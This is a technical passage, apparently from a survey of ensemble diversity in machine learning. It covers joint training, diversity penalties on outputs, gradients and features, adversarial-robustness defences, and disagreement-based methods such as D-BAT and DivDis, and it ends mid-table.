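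Collusion appeared mainly as β approached 1, so Jeffares and colleagues suggest that partly joint training may work. Their ensembles of small convolutional networks had the lowest test loss at intermediate values of β. They also tried to prevent collusion by leaving random members out of each training step. This reduced diversity, but each member learned from less data and became weaker, which cancelled the benefit.

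### Small networks gain and large networks lose

Whether a diversity term helps depends heavily on the size of the members. In *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019) found that when they trained large networks jointly, one member came to dominate the ensemble. In every trial, the dominant member was the one with the lowest error after three passes through the training data. In one ensemble of ten convolutional networks, only one developed strong filters, the pattern detectors in a network's first layer. Networks too small for the task did not show this effect. The best value of β also moved away from joint training as the members' capacity grew. Jeffares and colleagues regard dominance as a symptom of collusion.

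*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) is the largest test of diversity terms. They trained 574 ensembles of three or four networks on four image collections, using four measures of diversity. The first was diversity as defined earlier, and the second was the variance of the probabilities that members give to the right answer. The other two used the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a distance between sets of probabilities. One compared each member with the average of the others, and the other compared all the members at once. The objective rewarded each measure in some runs and penalised it in others.

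The table counts a change in accuracy only if it fell more than two standard errors from that of an ordinary ensemble.

| Members and term | Helped | No clear change | Hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small networks, diversity rewarded | 66 | 7 | 12 |
| Large networks, diversity rewarded | 14 | 38 | 82 |
| Small networks, diversity penalised | 3 | 33 | 46 |
| Large networks, diversity penalised | 37 | 78 | 40 |

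Rewarding diversity usually helped small networks and hurt large ones. Penalising diversity usually made no clear difference to large networks, and when it did, it helped almost as often as it hurt. For small networks, the effect of rewarding diversity depended on how it was measured. Rewarding the variance helped in all 20 cases, while rewarding each member's divergence from the others helped in 10 of 23 and hurt in 11.

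"Large" here means networks such as ResNet-18, which was already small by 2023 standards. On ImageNet, three ResNet-18s reached 71.49% accuracy with independent training, 71.10% at β = 0.5 and 70.16% at β = 0.9. A reward at β = 0.9 therefore lowered accuracy by 1.3 points, compared with 5.4 points for fully joint training in the experiment by Jeffares and colleagues. The set-ups differ, but the comparison fits their finding that the damage occurs mostly near β = 1.

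Diversity can also come from mixing different designs, which need not make any member worse. Abe and colleagues tested this on more than 1,000 further ensembles of networks trained independently in the ordinary way. When the members were equally good on average, ensembles of mixed designs did slightly better than ensembles of a single design. Using better members helped much more, even though their predictions were more similar. The best ensembles had the strongest members and very little diversity.

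The pattern was reversed for decision trees, where the best random forest was also the most diverse. Abe and colleagues found the transition between the two patterns in a simple classifier whose size they could vary. Ensembles of these classifiers improved steadily as the members grew. Diversity rose until the members were just large enough to fit all the training data and then fell, so the later improvement came entirely from better members.

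### Why separating correct members is costly

Large classifiers get most answers right and give them probabilities close to 1. Abe and colleagues argue that making these classifiers' predictions differ is therefore harmful. Suppose two members of an ensemble classify an image of a 3, and each gives "3" a probability of 0.98. The ensemble's cross-entropy loss is 0.02. Neither probability can rise by more than 0.02, so a large difference requires one member to become less confident in "3". If the probabilities change to 0.99 and 0.40, their mean is 0.695 and the loss rises to 0.36. If they change to 0.99 and 0.005, the mean falls below one half, and the ensemble predicts "8" if the remaining probability is all on "8".

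When the members are uncertain, the same separation can leave their mean prediction unchanged, as when two probabilities of 0.5 move to 0.9 and 0.1. Small networks are uncertain or wrong more often than large ones, so diversity can help them more and harm them less.

Abe and colleagues found that most of the test images on which the reward increased diversity were ones that an ordinary ensemble classified correctly. This was true for both small and large networks. A diversity term would not harm correct predictions if it acted only on inputs that the ensemble gets wrong, but this is hard to achieve because the term would have to detect errors on new images without labels.

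If this argument is right, large networks trained with squared error should tolerate a diversity reward, because numerical outputs have no upper limit. Two members that both predict 10, for example, can move to 8 and 12 without changing their mean. Abe and colleagues trained large networks on image labels with squared error instead of cross-entropy, and rewarding diversity improved 12 of 16 ensembles. When they kept cross-entropy but added label smoothing, which discourages probabilities near 1, the reward did less damage, though accuracy still tended to fall as the reward grew.

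This cannot be the only cause of the problem, because joint training did worse in the CIFAR experiments of Jeffares and colleagues even when the ensemble averaged scores. Scores have no upper limit, so one member's score can rise as another's falls.

Diversity terms have had some success on measures other than accuracy. In a survey of earlier methods, Abe and colleagues list one that improved calibration and another that made ensembles more resistant to one kind of adversarial input. Among methods that used only the training set, the reported gains in accuracy were below two points. In Abe and colleagues' own experiments, diversity terms improved both accuracy and calibration for small networks and worsened both for large ones.

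With the coloured digits, the colour network and the shape network agree on every training image, so rewarding different outputs on those images does not push either network towards the other rule. It can only make one of them wrong or less confident.

### How much disagreement a vote needs

Whether disagreement is worth having depends on how large it is relative to the members' error. Theisen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *When are ensembles really effective?*, define two ratios for a majority vote:

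$$\mathrm{EIR}=\frac{\text{average error}-\text{error of the vote}}{\text{average error}},\qquad \mathrm{DER}=\frac{\text{average disagreement between two members}}{\text{average error}}.$$

EIR, the ensemble improvement rate, is the fraction of the members' average error that voting removes. DER is the disagreement-error ratio. For a task with $K$ possible answers, they prove that

$$\frac{2(K-1)}{K}\,\mathrm{DER}-\frac{3K-4}{K}\;\le\;\mathrm{EIR}\;\le\;\mathrm{DER}.$$

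Suppose the members err on 20% of inputs in a ten-class task. If they disagree on 10%, DER is 0.5, so voting can remove at most half of the error. If they disagree on 32%, DER is 1.6, so voting removes at least 28% of the error, leaving 14.4% or less. The lower limit guarantees an improvement only when DER is above about 1.44.

The theorem requires the ensemble to be "competent". *OxEnsemble* (2025), which applies these bounds to classifiers trained on little data, informally describes competence as the vote doing at least as well as the average member. This condition excludes cases like the earlier one, where a vote of three models did worse than each of them.

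Ordinary neural networks often fall in the range where the theorem is not very informative. DER was 0.91 for the CIFAR-10 networks of Jiang and colleagues that differed only in their starting parameters. At that value, voting could in principle remove most of the networks' error, but the theorem's lower limit guarantees no improvement. More generally, if an ensemble is calibrated so that disagreement equals error, its DER is 1.

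Training models to disagree more does not necessarily raise the ratio of disagreement to average error. If a diversity term increases disagreement from 5% to 9% but also increases the average error from 5% to 10%, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.9. This lowers the upper limit on the fraction of the average error that voting can remove, and the individual models are also worse.

In 2003 Ludmila Kuncheva and Christopher Whitaker compared ten measures of diversity and found that they were closely related to one another but only weakly related to the accuracy of the ensemble's vote. They doubted that such measures were much use for building ensembles. A different measure is unlikely to solve the problem for neural networks either, because Abe and colleagues found that theirs was highly correlated with three others in common use.

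### Joint training that works

Two papers from 2026 question whether collusion explains why joint training fails. In *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art*, Özdogan, Bronstein and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise speech sounds from recordings of a listener's brain activity. Single recordings are very noisy, so the network processes 10 or 100 recordings of the same sound and averages the scores. Training minimises the loss of that average, as in joint training.

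This method was the best of those tested in six of seven settings. With 100 recordings per sound, it reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each class) of 64.1%. The same network design reached 56.5% when the recordings were averaged before input, and only 11.3% when it was trained on single recordings and its probabilities were averaged afterwards. The exception was a task with imagined digits, where averaging the probabilities afterwards was more accurate, at 52.6% to 41.8%.

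Özdogan and colleagues object that joint training does not reward members for inflating their diversity, because if the combined prediction stays the same, any rise in diversity raises the average loss by an equal amount. The arithmetic is correct, and it is a fair criticism of descriptions in which joint training rewards fake diversity. But collusion does not need a reward, since at β = 1 members can drift apart without increasing the training loss.

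The experiment also has no separate members. One network with one set of parameters processes every recording, so it cannot add a positive offset for one member and a negative offset for another. The result shows that a loss on averaged scores can produce variation that is useful on new data, but not that several separate networks would learn to do the same.

Lin, Frazier and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Optimisation Landscape for Particle Mixtures*, do train separate members, and they give a different explanation. For an ensemble that averages probabilities, let $p_j$ be the probability that member $j$ gives to the right answer on one example. The weight of that example in the member's update is

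$$w_j=\beta\,\frac{p_j}{\sum_k p_k}+\frac{1-\beta}{M}.$$

At β = 1 only the first term remains, and each member's weight is its share of the total probability that the members assign to the right answer. If two members assign it probabilities of 0.99 and 0.001, the second member's weight is about 0.001, even though it is the one that needs correcting. Under independent training its weight would be 0.5. Lin and colleagues call this responsibility starvation. It could also explain why one member comes to dominate, since a member that gets ahead early receives more of the training signal from then on.

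Even a small weight on the average loss prevents starvation. At β = 0.9 the second member's weight is about 0.051, fifty times higher than at β = 1. (Lin and colleagues number the scale the other way round, so their 0.1 is 0.9 here.)

They tested this on four language models and eight multiple-choice benchmarks, using ensembles of eight low-rank adapters. These are small sets of extra parameters added to a model whose own parameters stay fixed. With Llama 3.2-3B and fully joint training, one adapter had a share below 0.01 on 75% of the test questions in one benchmark, whereas an equal split would give each adapter 0.125. Training at β = 0.9 gave a lower ensemble loss on held-out questions for all four models, and much lower for three. Starvation was less severe in more capable models, whose adapters start out assigning a higher probability to the right answer.

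Lin and colleagues argue that joint training fails here because of poor optimisation rather than overfitting. With Qwen3-4B, fully joint training ended with a higher ensemble loss on the training data than any of the other five values of β, even though that loss was its objective. This matches the slow fall in training loss that Jeffares and colleagues saw on CIFAR, but it does not explain the larger generalisation gap they also found. Poor optimisation and overfitting may both occur, in proportions that depend on the model and the length of training.

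A second experiment used a task that no single member could fit, because each member was a simple logistic regression and fitting the data required combining two. With eight members, fully joint training got stuck in a poor solution in 14 of 24 runs, and 9 were still stuck after training for five times as long. At β = 0.99, all 24 runs found the right combination. The fully joint runs that succeeded had the lowest held-out loss, 0.362 compared with 0.376 at β = 0.99, while values of β at or below 0.9 gave 0.425 or more. For members this simple, the ensemble loss was the right objective but hard to minimise directly, which is consistent with the gains Abe and colleagues found for small networks.

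The newer work therefore changes the explanation more than the practical finding. Lin and colleagues themselves recommend against fully joint training, and they cite another 2026 study in which joint fine-tuning of language models brought small gains at best. In their adapter results, β = 0.9 beat β = 1, but independent training also beat β = 1 in the image experiments. The more important comparison is between β = 0.9 and β = 0, and on ImageNet β = 0 was better.

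## Diversity terms on gradients and features

Rewarding different answers on labelled images tends to harm large networks, so some methods instead reward differences in how the networks reach their answers. Two networks can reach the same answer in different ways, as the colour and shape networks do. These methods can compare input gradients, which measure how the output changes as each input feature changes, or internal features, which are the numbers that a network's intermediate layers compute. Making either of these differ need not make any network wrong on the training data.

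### Perpendicular input gradients

Terms on training answers give members no reason to differ where there are no data. Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, therefore look at how each model's output changes just beyond the training points. They call two models locally independent at an input if the small change that raises one model's output fastest leaves the other's output unchanged. For very small changes, this means that the two input gradients are perpendicular. Their objective adds a penalty for gradients that are not:

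$$L=\sum_m \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss of }f_m\big]+\lambda\sum_{\ell\neq m}\mathbb{E}\big[\cos^2\big(\nabla_x f_m(x),\nabla_x f_\ell(x)\big)\big].$$

Here $\nabla_x$ is the gradient with respect to the input, not the parameters. The squared cosine is 0 when two gradients are perpendicular and 1 when they point in the same or opposite directions, so a model can't reduce the penalty by reversing its gradient. The penalty needs no labels. If tiny random noise is added to an input, the squared cosine equals the squared correlation between the resulting changes in the two models' outputs.

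To see the effect in the coloured digits, suppose each image has only two features, colour (+1 for red, −1 for green) and shape (+1 for a 3, −1 for an 8). A linear model's score is a weighted sum of these features, so its input gradient is its weights. The model predicts "3" if the score is above zero. If the first model's score is 2 × colour and the second's is $a$ × colour + $b$ × shape, the penalty is $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$.

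| Score of the second model | On a red 3 (training) | Penalty | On a green 3 (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × colour | 2 | 1 | −2 |
| colour + shape | 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 × shape | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three versions fit the training data equally well, because colour and shape always match there and only $a+b$ affects the loss. The penalty favours shape, and even a small λ can be enough because moving weight from colour to shape doesn't worsen the fit. The first model then predicts "8" for a green 3, and the second predicts "3".

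The first model can use shape as well as colour. If its score is 2 × colour + shape, a second model with perpendicular weights has a score proportional to 2 × shape − colour and is still right on every training image. Any two linear models of these features that are right on every training image and have perpendicular weights disagree on every green 3 and red 8.

Ross and colleagues tested the method with small networks. On artificial two-feature datasets with gaps in the data, independent training gave nearly identical models, while the gradient penalty gave clearly different ones over a wide range of λ. Negative correlation learning was much harder to tune, because at low weights its two models had identical decision boundaries, and at weights of 2 or more one of them did no better than random guessing.

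They also created a distribution shift in five standard datasets by training on the half of the points nearest the centre and testing on the rest. Compared with independent training, the gradient penalty raised the AUROC from 0.87 to 0.96 on radar data and from 0.92 to 0.96 on mushrooms, and changed it by at most 0.01 on the other three datasets.

The penalty's benefit also depended on the amount of data. In predicting deaths in intensive care from 1,000 patient visits, the penalty raised the AUROC from 0.684 to 0.711. With more than a million visits, the AUROC was 0.750 with or without the penalty, and validation selected the weakest penalty available. We would expect this from underspecification, since more rules fit a small dataset.

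The hospital models also gave some evidence that the members had learned different rules. Ordinary networks linked high creatinine, a sign of kidney trouble, with a slightly lower risk of death, which confused clinicians. These networks had relied on blood urea nitrogen, which carries much of the same information, instead of creatinine. When trained with the penalty, one of the two models linked high creatinine with a higher risk.

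### Different gradients with the same answers

Ross and colleagues found that gradient similarity was often close to the correlation between members' errors when methods did not optimise it. This suggested that it could be a useful label-free measure of diversity. Optimising it weakened the relationship. On a random split of the mushroom data, the penalty reduced the squared cosine to 0, but the error correlation was still 0.9. On the full hospital dataset, the squared cosine fell from 0.9 to 0.3, while the error correlation fell only from 0.9 to 0.8.

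On real images, two networks can easily avoid the penalty while relying on the same feature. Suppose one network judges a digit's colour from the left half of the image and another from the right half. Their gradients involve different pixels, so they are perpendicular and the penalty is zero. But both networks have learned to rely on colour, and because each digit has a single colour, they give the same answer to every image, including the green 3s.

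Ross and colleagues recognise this problem and propose measuring gradients only along directions in which real inputs vary. When a digit changes colour, both halves change together. The two networks respond identically along that direction, so the penalty rises to 1. The correction requires knowing how real inputs vary, and for photographs another model has to estimate this.

The penalty also depends on the features' units. Two models with weights (2, 1) and (−1, 2) are perpendicular, so their penalty is 0. If colour is recorded in units that make its values ten times larger, the same models have weights (0.2, 1) and (−0.1, 2), and their penalty rises to 0.94 although their answers are the same. Ross and colleagues recommend putting all features on a common scale first.

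These examples suggest that a diversity term on a model's internals guarantees different behaviour only where the internal quantity determines the behaviour. One can test this for any such term by looking for two models that satisfy the term but give the same answers on the inputs that matter. The left-half and right-half image networks are such a pair, while in the two-feature example no such pair fits the training data.

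### Dissimilar internal features

Das and Dutta Roy (2022), in *Knowledge Diversification in Ensembles of Identical Neural Networks*, use a diversity term that rewards the mean squared difference between two networks' internal features. The term compares the features layer by layer and channel by channel, where a channel is the output of one feature detector. In some runs, one network's weights went to zero while the other trained normally, which made the features very different but left only one working network. Das and Dutta Roy prevented this by adding a term that keeps the two networks' losses close together.

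The gains on ImageNet were small. Two ResNet-18s reached 71.59% with the feature term and 71.01% without it, and two ResNet-50s reached 77.06% with it and 76.96% without it.

Two working networks can have a large mean squared difference between their features without differing in any useful way, because the order of the channels is arbitrary. Suppose a layer outputs the features (1, 3) and the next layer gives them weights of 2 and 1, for a total of 5. A second network that swaps both the features and the weights computes 3 × 1 + 1 × 2, which is also 5. The mean squared difference between their features is 4, even though both networks compute the same function.

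Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, use a measure that ignores the order of channels. They train one network, then train a second with a penalty on how well a linear combination of the first network's features predicts the second's. Swapping channels does not lower this penalty, since a linear combination can swap them back.

With ResNet-34s on CIFAR-10, the penalty made features in the middle layers almost completely dissimilar but changed the networks' answers much less. Wald and colleagues measured shared errors with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 if two models err in exactly the same way and 0 if their errors coincide only as often as they would by chance. Kappa for two networks fell from 0.52 to between 0.44 and 0.46, depending on the layer. The pair's combined accuracy rose from 95.4% to between 95.5% and 95.7%, while the second network's own accuracy fell slightly.

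The effect is small partly because both networks must still produce the same labels. Later layers can turn dissimilar features from the middle of the networks into matching answers, and the features near the output did remain more similar.

### Defending against adversarial inputs

Adversarial inputs are a harder test of these proxies, because an attacker searches for cases where they fail. An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change, often invisible to people, chosen to make a model answer wrongly. Such changes frequently transfer, meaning that one crafted to fool one model also fools another trained on the same data. If members had different weaknesses, the others could outvote a member that was fooled.

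Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, tried to achieve this through the probabilities that members give to wrong answers. For each training image, they remove the right answer from each member's probabilities and rescale what remains to a vector $v_k$ of length 1. Their method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), minimises

$$\sum_k \text{loss}_k-\alpha H(\bar p)-\beta\log\det(V^\top V),$$

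where the columns of $V$ are the vectors $v_k$, and $H(\bar p)$ is the entropy of the ensemble's probabilities, a measure of how spread out they are. (This β is not the weight between average loss and ensemble loss.) For two members, the determinant is $1-\cos^2\varphi$, where φ is the angle between their vectors, so the term again rewards perpendicularity.

Suppose two members classify a 3, with 3, 5 and 8 as the possible answers, and both give "3" a probability of 0.9. If both give the remaining 0.1 to "8", the determinant is 0. If one gives it to "5" and the other to "8", the determinant is 1. The probability of "3" is 0.9 in both cases, so this kind of diversity avoids the harm that Abe and colleagues found when correct predictions move apart. Pang and colleagues expected members trained this way to make different mistakes when attacked.

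The determinant depends only on the direction of the vectors, so it can be 1 even if the members give wrong answers a total probability of one in a million. Pang and colleagues prove that, without the entropy term, the best solution is the same as in ordinary training, with probability 1 on the right answer. The entropy term keeps some probability on the wrong answers, which the members can then distribute differently.

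The ADP experiments used ensembles of three small networks on CIFAR-10. The attacker had full access to the ensemble and could change each pixel by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under one standard attack, accuracy was 48.4% with ADP and 23.4% with ordinary training. The entropy term alone gave 43.2%, so most of the claimed gain did not come from the diversity term. On unaltered images, ADP reduced the ensemble's error slightly, from 6.78% to 6.56%, although each member's error rose.

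In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) tested the released ensemble with stronger attacks at the same perturbation size and reduced its accuracy from 48.4% to 0%. They found that the original attacks had stopped before reaching full strength. They also weakened twelve other published defences, so poor evaluation was not limited to this diversity term.

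Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, found that 60% to 70% of adversarial inputs still transferred between ensemble members trained with ADP. The members shared many weaknesses even though they gave different probabilities to wrong answers on ordinary images.

### Targeting shared weaknesses

DVERGE, the method that Yang and colleagues propose, trains on the weaknesses themselves. It takes an image $x_s$ with label $y_s$ and makes a small change to it, so that one member's internal features resemble those of some other image $x$. The altered image still looks like $x_s$ to a person, but that member tends to treat it as $x$. DVERGE then trains every other member to give it the label $y_s$:

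$$\min_{f_i}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{j\neq i}\text{loss of }f_i\text{ on }\big(x'_j(x,x_s),\,y_s\big),$$

where $x'_j$ is the image altered to mislead member $j$. Yang and colleagues first considered rewarding each member for a high loss when it is asked to label these images as member $j$ does. That reward has no upper limit and could make training diverge, much like the β objective above 1. Asking for the correct label instead gives the objective a minimum.

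Transfer between members fell to 3–6%. This is strong evidence that the members have different weaknesses, because transfer measures how one member handles inputs that fool another. The ensemble still isn't secure, because an attacker with full access can search for one change that fools several members at once, even if changes aimed at one member don't transfer to the others. Yang and colleagues describe DVERGE's robustness to such attackers as "still quite low" and suggest combining it with adversarial training, which trains a model on attacks against itself. The combination was more accurate on ordinary images than adversarial training alone, but less robust to large changes by an attacker with full access.

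*TRS* (2021) returns to input gradients and explains why making them perpendicular is not enough. Gradients describe a model only in the immediate neighbourhood of an input. If they turn sharply, two models can have perpendicular gradients almost everywhere and still have decision boundaries that lie very close together, so the same small change crosses both. The paper bounds the probability that a targeted attack transfers between models $F$ and $G$ by

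$$\frac{\xi_F+\xi_G}{\ell_{\min}-\varepsilon B\Big(1+\sqrt{\tfrac{1+S}{2}}\Big)-c\,\varepsilon^2},$$

provided the denominator is positive. Here $\xi_F$ and $\xi_G$ are the models' average losses on ordinary data, $\ell_{\min}$ is the smallest loss either has for the attacker's chosen answer, and ε is the size of the change. $B$ limits the length of the gradients, $c$ limits how fast they turn, and $S$ is the largest cosine between the two models' gradients at any input. Lowering $S$ from 1 to 0 reduces the factor in brackets only from 2 to 1.71. $B$ and $c$ can shrink much further, so the bound gives smoothness at least as large a role as perpendicularity.

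For each pair of members, the TRS method therefore penalises both the absolute cosine between their gradients and the largest gradients in a small region around each training image. The paper compared TRS with several alternatives on CIFAR-10, using the same kind of attack as Pang and colleagues but with more steps.

| Training method | Accuracy, changes up to 0.01 | Accuracy, changes up to 0.02 |
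|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular gradients only | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ADP | 9.0% | 0.1% |
| Perpendicular gradients, small at the training images | 15.7% | 0.5% |
| DVERGE | 37.1% | 10.5% |
| TRS | 50.5% | 15.1% |

The gradient term alone gave no protection, though a weaker test would have hidden this. Under a one-step attack with changes of up to 0.02, the ensemble trained only for perpendicular gradients kept 56.1% accuracy, compared with 44.2% for TRS. Such attacks follow the gradient, so training that alters gradients can weaken them without making the model more robust.

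The scores in the table are probably too high as well. ADP kept 9.0% accuracy in this evaluation, but Tramèr and colleagues had reduced it to 0% at the same perturbation size. This evaluation was apparently weaker than theirs, so the scores for DVERGE and TRS are better read as upper limits on robustness than as estimates of it.

More recent work suggests that the choice of diversity term matters little. *Two is Better than One* (2025) tested the ADP loss, the DVERGE loss and an earlier gradient-based loss in the same newer ensemble defence. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the results differed by less than two points on every accuracy measure. Evaluation also remains a problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) found very little robustness in another ensemble whose input gradients looked meaningful to people. *Reducing information dependency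 does not cause training data privacy* (2026) notes that researchers still often measure robustness badly, and that AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, has become a popular benchmark in response. A fixed set makes comparisons easier, but Tramèr and colleagues argue that a convincing evaluation has to be adapted to each defence.

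## Agreeing on labelled data while disagreeing on unlabelled data

Rewarding models for giving different answers on labelled images makes some of those answers worse, and rewarding them for having different gradients or features can leave their answers on new images unchanged. Diversity no longer conflicts with accuracy if every model has to fit the labelled data and the diversity term applies only to unlabelled inputs whose answers the labelled data doesn't determine. In the coloured digits, those inputs are the green 3s and red 8s.

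Zhang and Zhou (2009), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data to Enhance Ensemble Diversity*, set out this idea for small classifiers. In their method, each classifier $f_k$ has an output between −1 and 1, whose sign is the answer and whose size is the confidence. For $m$ classifiers and a set $U$ of unlabelled inputs, the objective is

$$\text{average loss on labelled data}+\gamma\cdot\frac{2}{m(m-1)}\sum_{p<q}\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{x\in U}f_p(x)f_q(x).$$

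The product $f_p(x)f_q(x)$ is 1 when two classifiers predict the same label with certainty, −1 when they predict opposite labels with certainty, and near 0 when either is uncertain. Minimising the objective therefore encourages the classifiers to disagree on $U$, while training on the labels keeps them in agreement on the labelled data.

Zhang and Zhou expected a pair of classifiers that differ on unlabelled inputs to make a better ensemble than a pair that agree, but this isn't guaranteed. For example, two shape networks agree on every green 3 and are right, while the predictions of a colour network and a shape network cancel out when averaged. The disagreeing pair is more useful to someone who doesn't know which rule is correct, because it contains both rules and a few extra labels can show which one works. Two methods from 2022, D-BAT and DivDis, train models with this in mind.

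### The worst-case argument for D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, derive D-BAT (diversity-by-disagreement training) from a question about an ordinary network $h_1$: how wrong could it be on new data without labels? Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of models that fit the training labels, and assume that it contains a rule $h^*$ that is also correct on the new data. The error of $h_1$ on the new data is its disagreement with $h^*$, so

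$$\mathrm{Dis}_{\text{new}}(h_1,h^*)\;\le\;\max_{h_2\in\mathcal H}\mathrm{Dis}_{\text{new}}(h_1,h_2).$$

The right-hand side is the largest disagreement between $h_1$ and any model that fits the training data. It requires no new labels.

Suppose $h_1$ is a colour network and the new digits come in random colours. If the models can use only colour and shape, every model that fits the training labels agrees with $h_1$ on the red 3s and green 8s. It can disagree with $h_1$ only on the green 3s and red 8s, which make up half of the images. The bound is therefore 0.5, which is also the colour network's true error.

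The bound is exact here only because there are so few possible rules. A large network can fit the training labels and still give almost any answers on other images, so the bound approaches 1 and is useless as an estimate.

The model $h_2$ is also useful on its own. When a question has two possible answers, one of two disagreeing models must be right, so if $h_1$ is wrong on most of the new images, a model that contradicts it there is right on most of them. But disagreeing on every new image only guarantees that the better model is right on at least half of them, because the two accuracies add up to 100%. To do better than that, $h_2$ must have learned a feature that works on the new data.

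### The agreement loss

In practice D-BAT minimises agreement instead of maximising disagreement, and it replaces the strict requirement to fit the training labels with an ordinary loss. With $h_1$ fixed, it trains $h_2$ to minimise

$$\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\text{labelled}}\big[\text{loss of }h_2\big]}_{\text{fit the labels}}+\alpha\,\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\text{unlabelled}}\big[-\log\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1)+p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)\big]}_{\text{agreement loss}},$$

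where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two models' probabilities for the answers 0 and 1. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the models differ if each draws its answer at random from its own probabilities.

Suppose the colour network $h_1$ gives a green 3 a probability of 0.99 of being an "8". If $h_2$ also gives "8" a probability of 0.99, the agreement loss is 3.92. The loss falls to 0.69 if $h_2$ gives "8" a probability of 0.5, and to 0.02 at 0.01. It cannot go below zero, so it avoids the runaway that occurs when the weight on diversity exceeds 1. It also has no effect where $h_1$ gives both answers a probability of 0.5, because the loss is then 0.69 whatever $h_2$ predicts.

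This is a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the count of matching answers. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that minimising it is not formally guaranteed to optimise the count. For questions with more than two answers, D-BAT takes one model's top answer and groups all the others as "not that answer".

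Pagliardini and colleagues also tried training both models at once, but found that this was unstable and tended to make both models more complicated than necessary. Training them in sequence keeps the simplest rule as $h_1$, which is useful because the simplest rule is sometimes the right one. To add a third model, D-BAT applies the agreement loss between it and each of the first two.

### When colour and shape predict equally well

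Pagliardini and colleagues prove that D-BAT finds the second feature in a simplified version of the coloured digits. Colour, shape and label each take the value 0 or 1. In the training data all three are equal, and in the unlabelled data colour and shape always differ. The first model has learned to output the colour's value.

| Colour | Shape | Answer of $h_1$ | What determines the answer of $h_2$ | Answer of $h_2$ |
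|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The label is 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | The label is 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | The agreement loss favours the opposite of $h_1$ | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | The agreement loss favours the opposite of $h_1$ | 1 |

The last column matches the shape in every row, so $h_2$ has learned shape and ignores colour.

The proof works because there are only four possible inputs, and either a label or the agreement loss fixes the answer for each one. Real images vary in many other ways. If the unlabelled digits have thicker strokes, for example, $h_2$ can use colour on thin digits and reverse its answers on thick ones. It then fits every label and contradicts $h_1$ on every unlabelled image without using shape. Pagliardini and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT fails when telling labelled images from unlabelled ones is easier than learning another feature.

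### What D-BAT achieved

D-BAT was compared with ordinary training on six datasets, with unlabelled images drawn from the same distribution as the test images. Each number is the test accuracy of a single network.

| Task | Change in the test data | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ten classes | Colours are random | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| Coats and dresses, each paired with a digit | Digits are random | 52.9% | 94.8% |
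| Cars and trucks, each paired with a digit | Digits are random | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds (water and land birds) | Backgrounds no longer match the birds | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue images) | Images come from another hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Office-Home (65 kinds of object) | Real-world pictures replace clip art and product images | 50.4% | 51.1% |

The large gain on the coloured digits fits the theorem. The unlabelled images are each given one of ten colours at random, so colour and shape indicate different digits in about nine images out of ten. The 12.3% from ordinary training is close to the roughly 10% that a rule based only on colour would achieve.

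However, the D-BAT column gives the better of two networks, which Pagliardini and colleagues chose by accuracy on labelled validation images. In the three tasks built from digits, the colours or digits in these images were random, as in the test set. The 90.2% therefore shows that one of the two networks had learned shape and could be identified using labels, not that D-BAT can find the right rule without labels.

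Camelyon17 is the best evidence that the method helps on a real distribution shift, because nobody built a shortcut into that dataset. When the unlabelled and test images came from different hospitals, the gain was smaller but still substantial, with an accuracy of 88.8%. The best weight on disagreement, α, was one millionth, the smallest value tried. Pagliardini and colleagues explain that large networks can easily disagree without learning a new feature, and that when the unlabelled data resemble the training data, too much weight on disagreement forces $h_2$ to make errors wherever $h_1$ is right.

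On Office-Home, the 0.7-point difference is within the variation between runs. One possible reason is that the dataset has 65 classes. A model can disagree with $h_1$ by giving any of 64 other answers, at most one of which is correct, so disagreement gives little guidance towards the right answer.

The networks can also form an ensemble that is less confident on unfamiliar images. Pagliardini and colleagues trained four networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using images from the other five as unlabelled data, and tested them on images from CIFAR-100. An ordinary ensemble often gave its top answer a probability above 0.9, whereas most of the D-BAT ensemble's top probabilities were below 0.7. The D-BAT ensemble was slightly less accurate on the trained classes, at 91.2% compared with 92%.

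All of these experiments need suitable unlabelled images. Pagliardini and colleagues tried to do without them by searching near each training point for a small change that makes the models disagree. This worked for points on a plane but not for images, because deep networks are so sensitive to small changes that the search nearly always finds one. A cruder alternative is to damage the training images, as in *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026), which trains classifiers to fit the labels on clean images and disagree on blurred ones.

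### Independent answers instead of opposite ones

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) developed DivDis at about the same time, in *Diversify and Disambiguate*. It uses one network with several heads instead of separate networks. The shared part of the network turns an image into features, and each head is a small classifier that predicts a label from them. Training all the heads together takes about twice as much computation per step as ordinary training, because each step processes an unlabelled batch as well as a labelled one.

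Lee and colleagues chose not to reward opposite answers because a model and its inverse disagree on every input even though both use the same feature. Suppose one head follows colour, answering "3" for red and "8" for green, and the unlabelled digits contain equal numbers of the four combinations of colour and digit. The table compares possible rules for a second head.

| Rule of the second head | Red 3 | Green 8 | Green 3 | Red 8 | Disagreement with the colour head | Mutual information |
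|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 3 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 0.69 |
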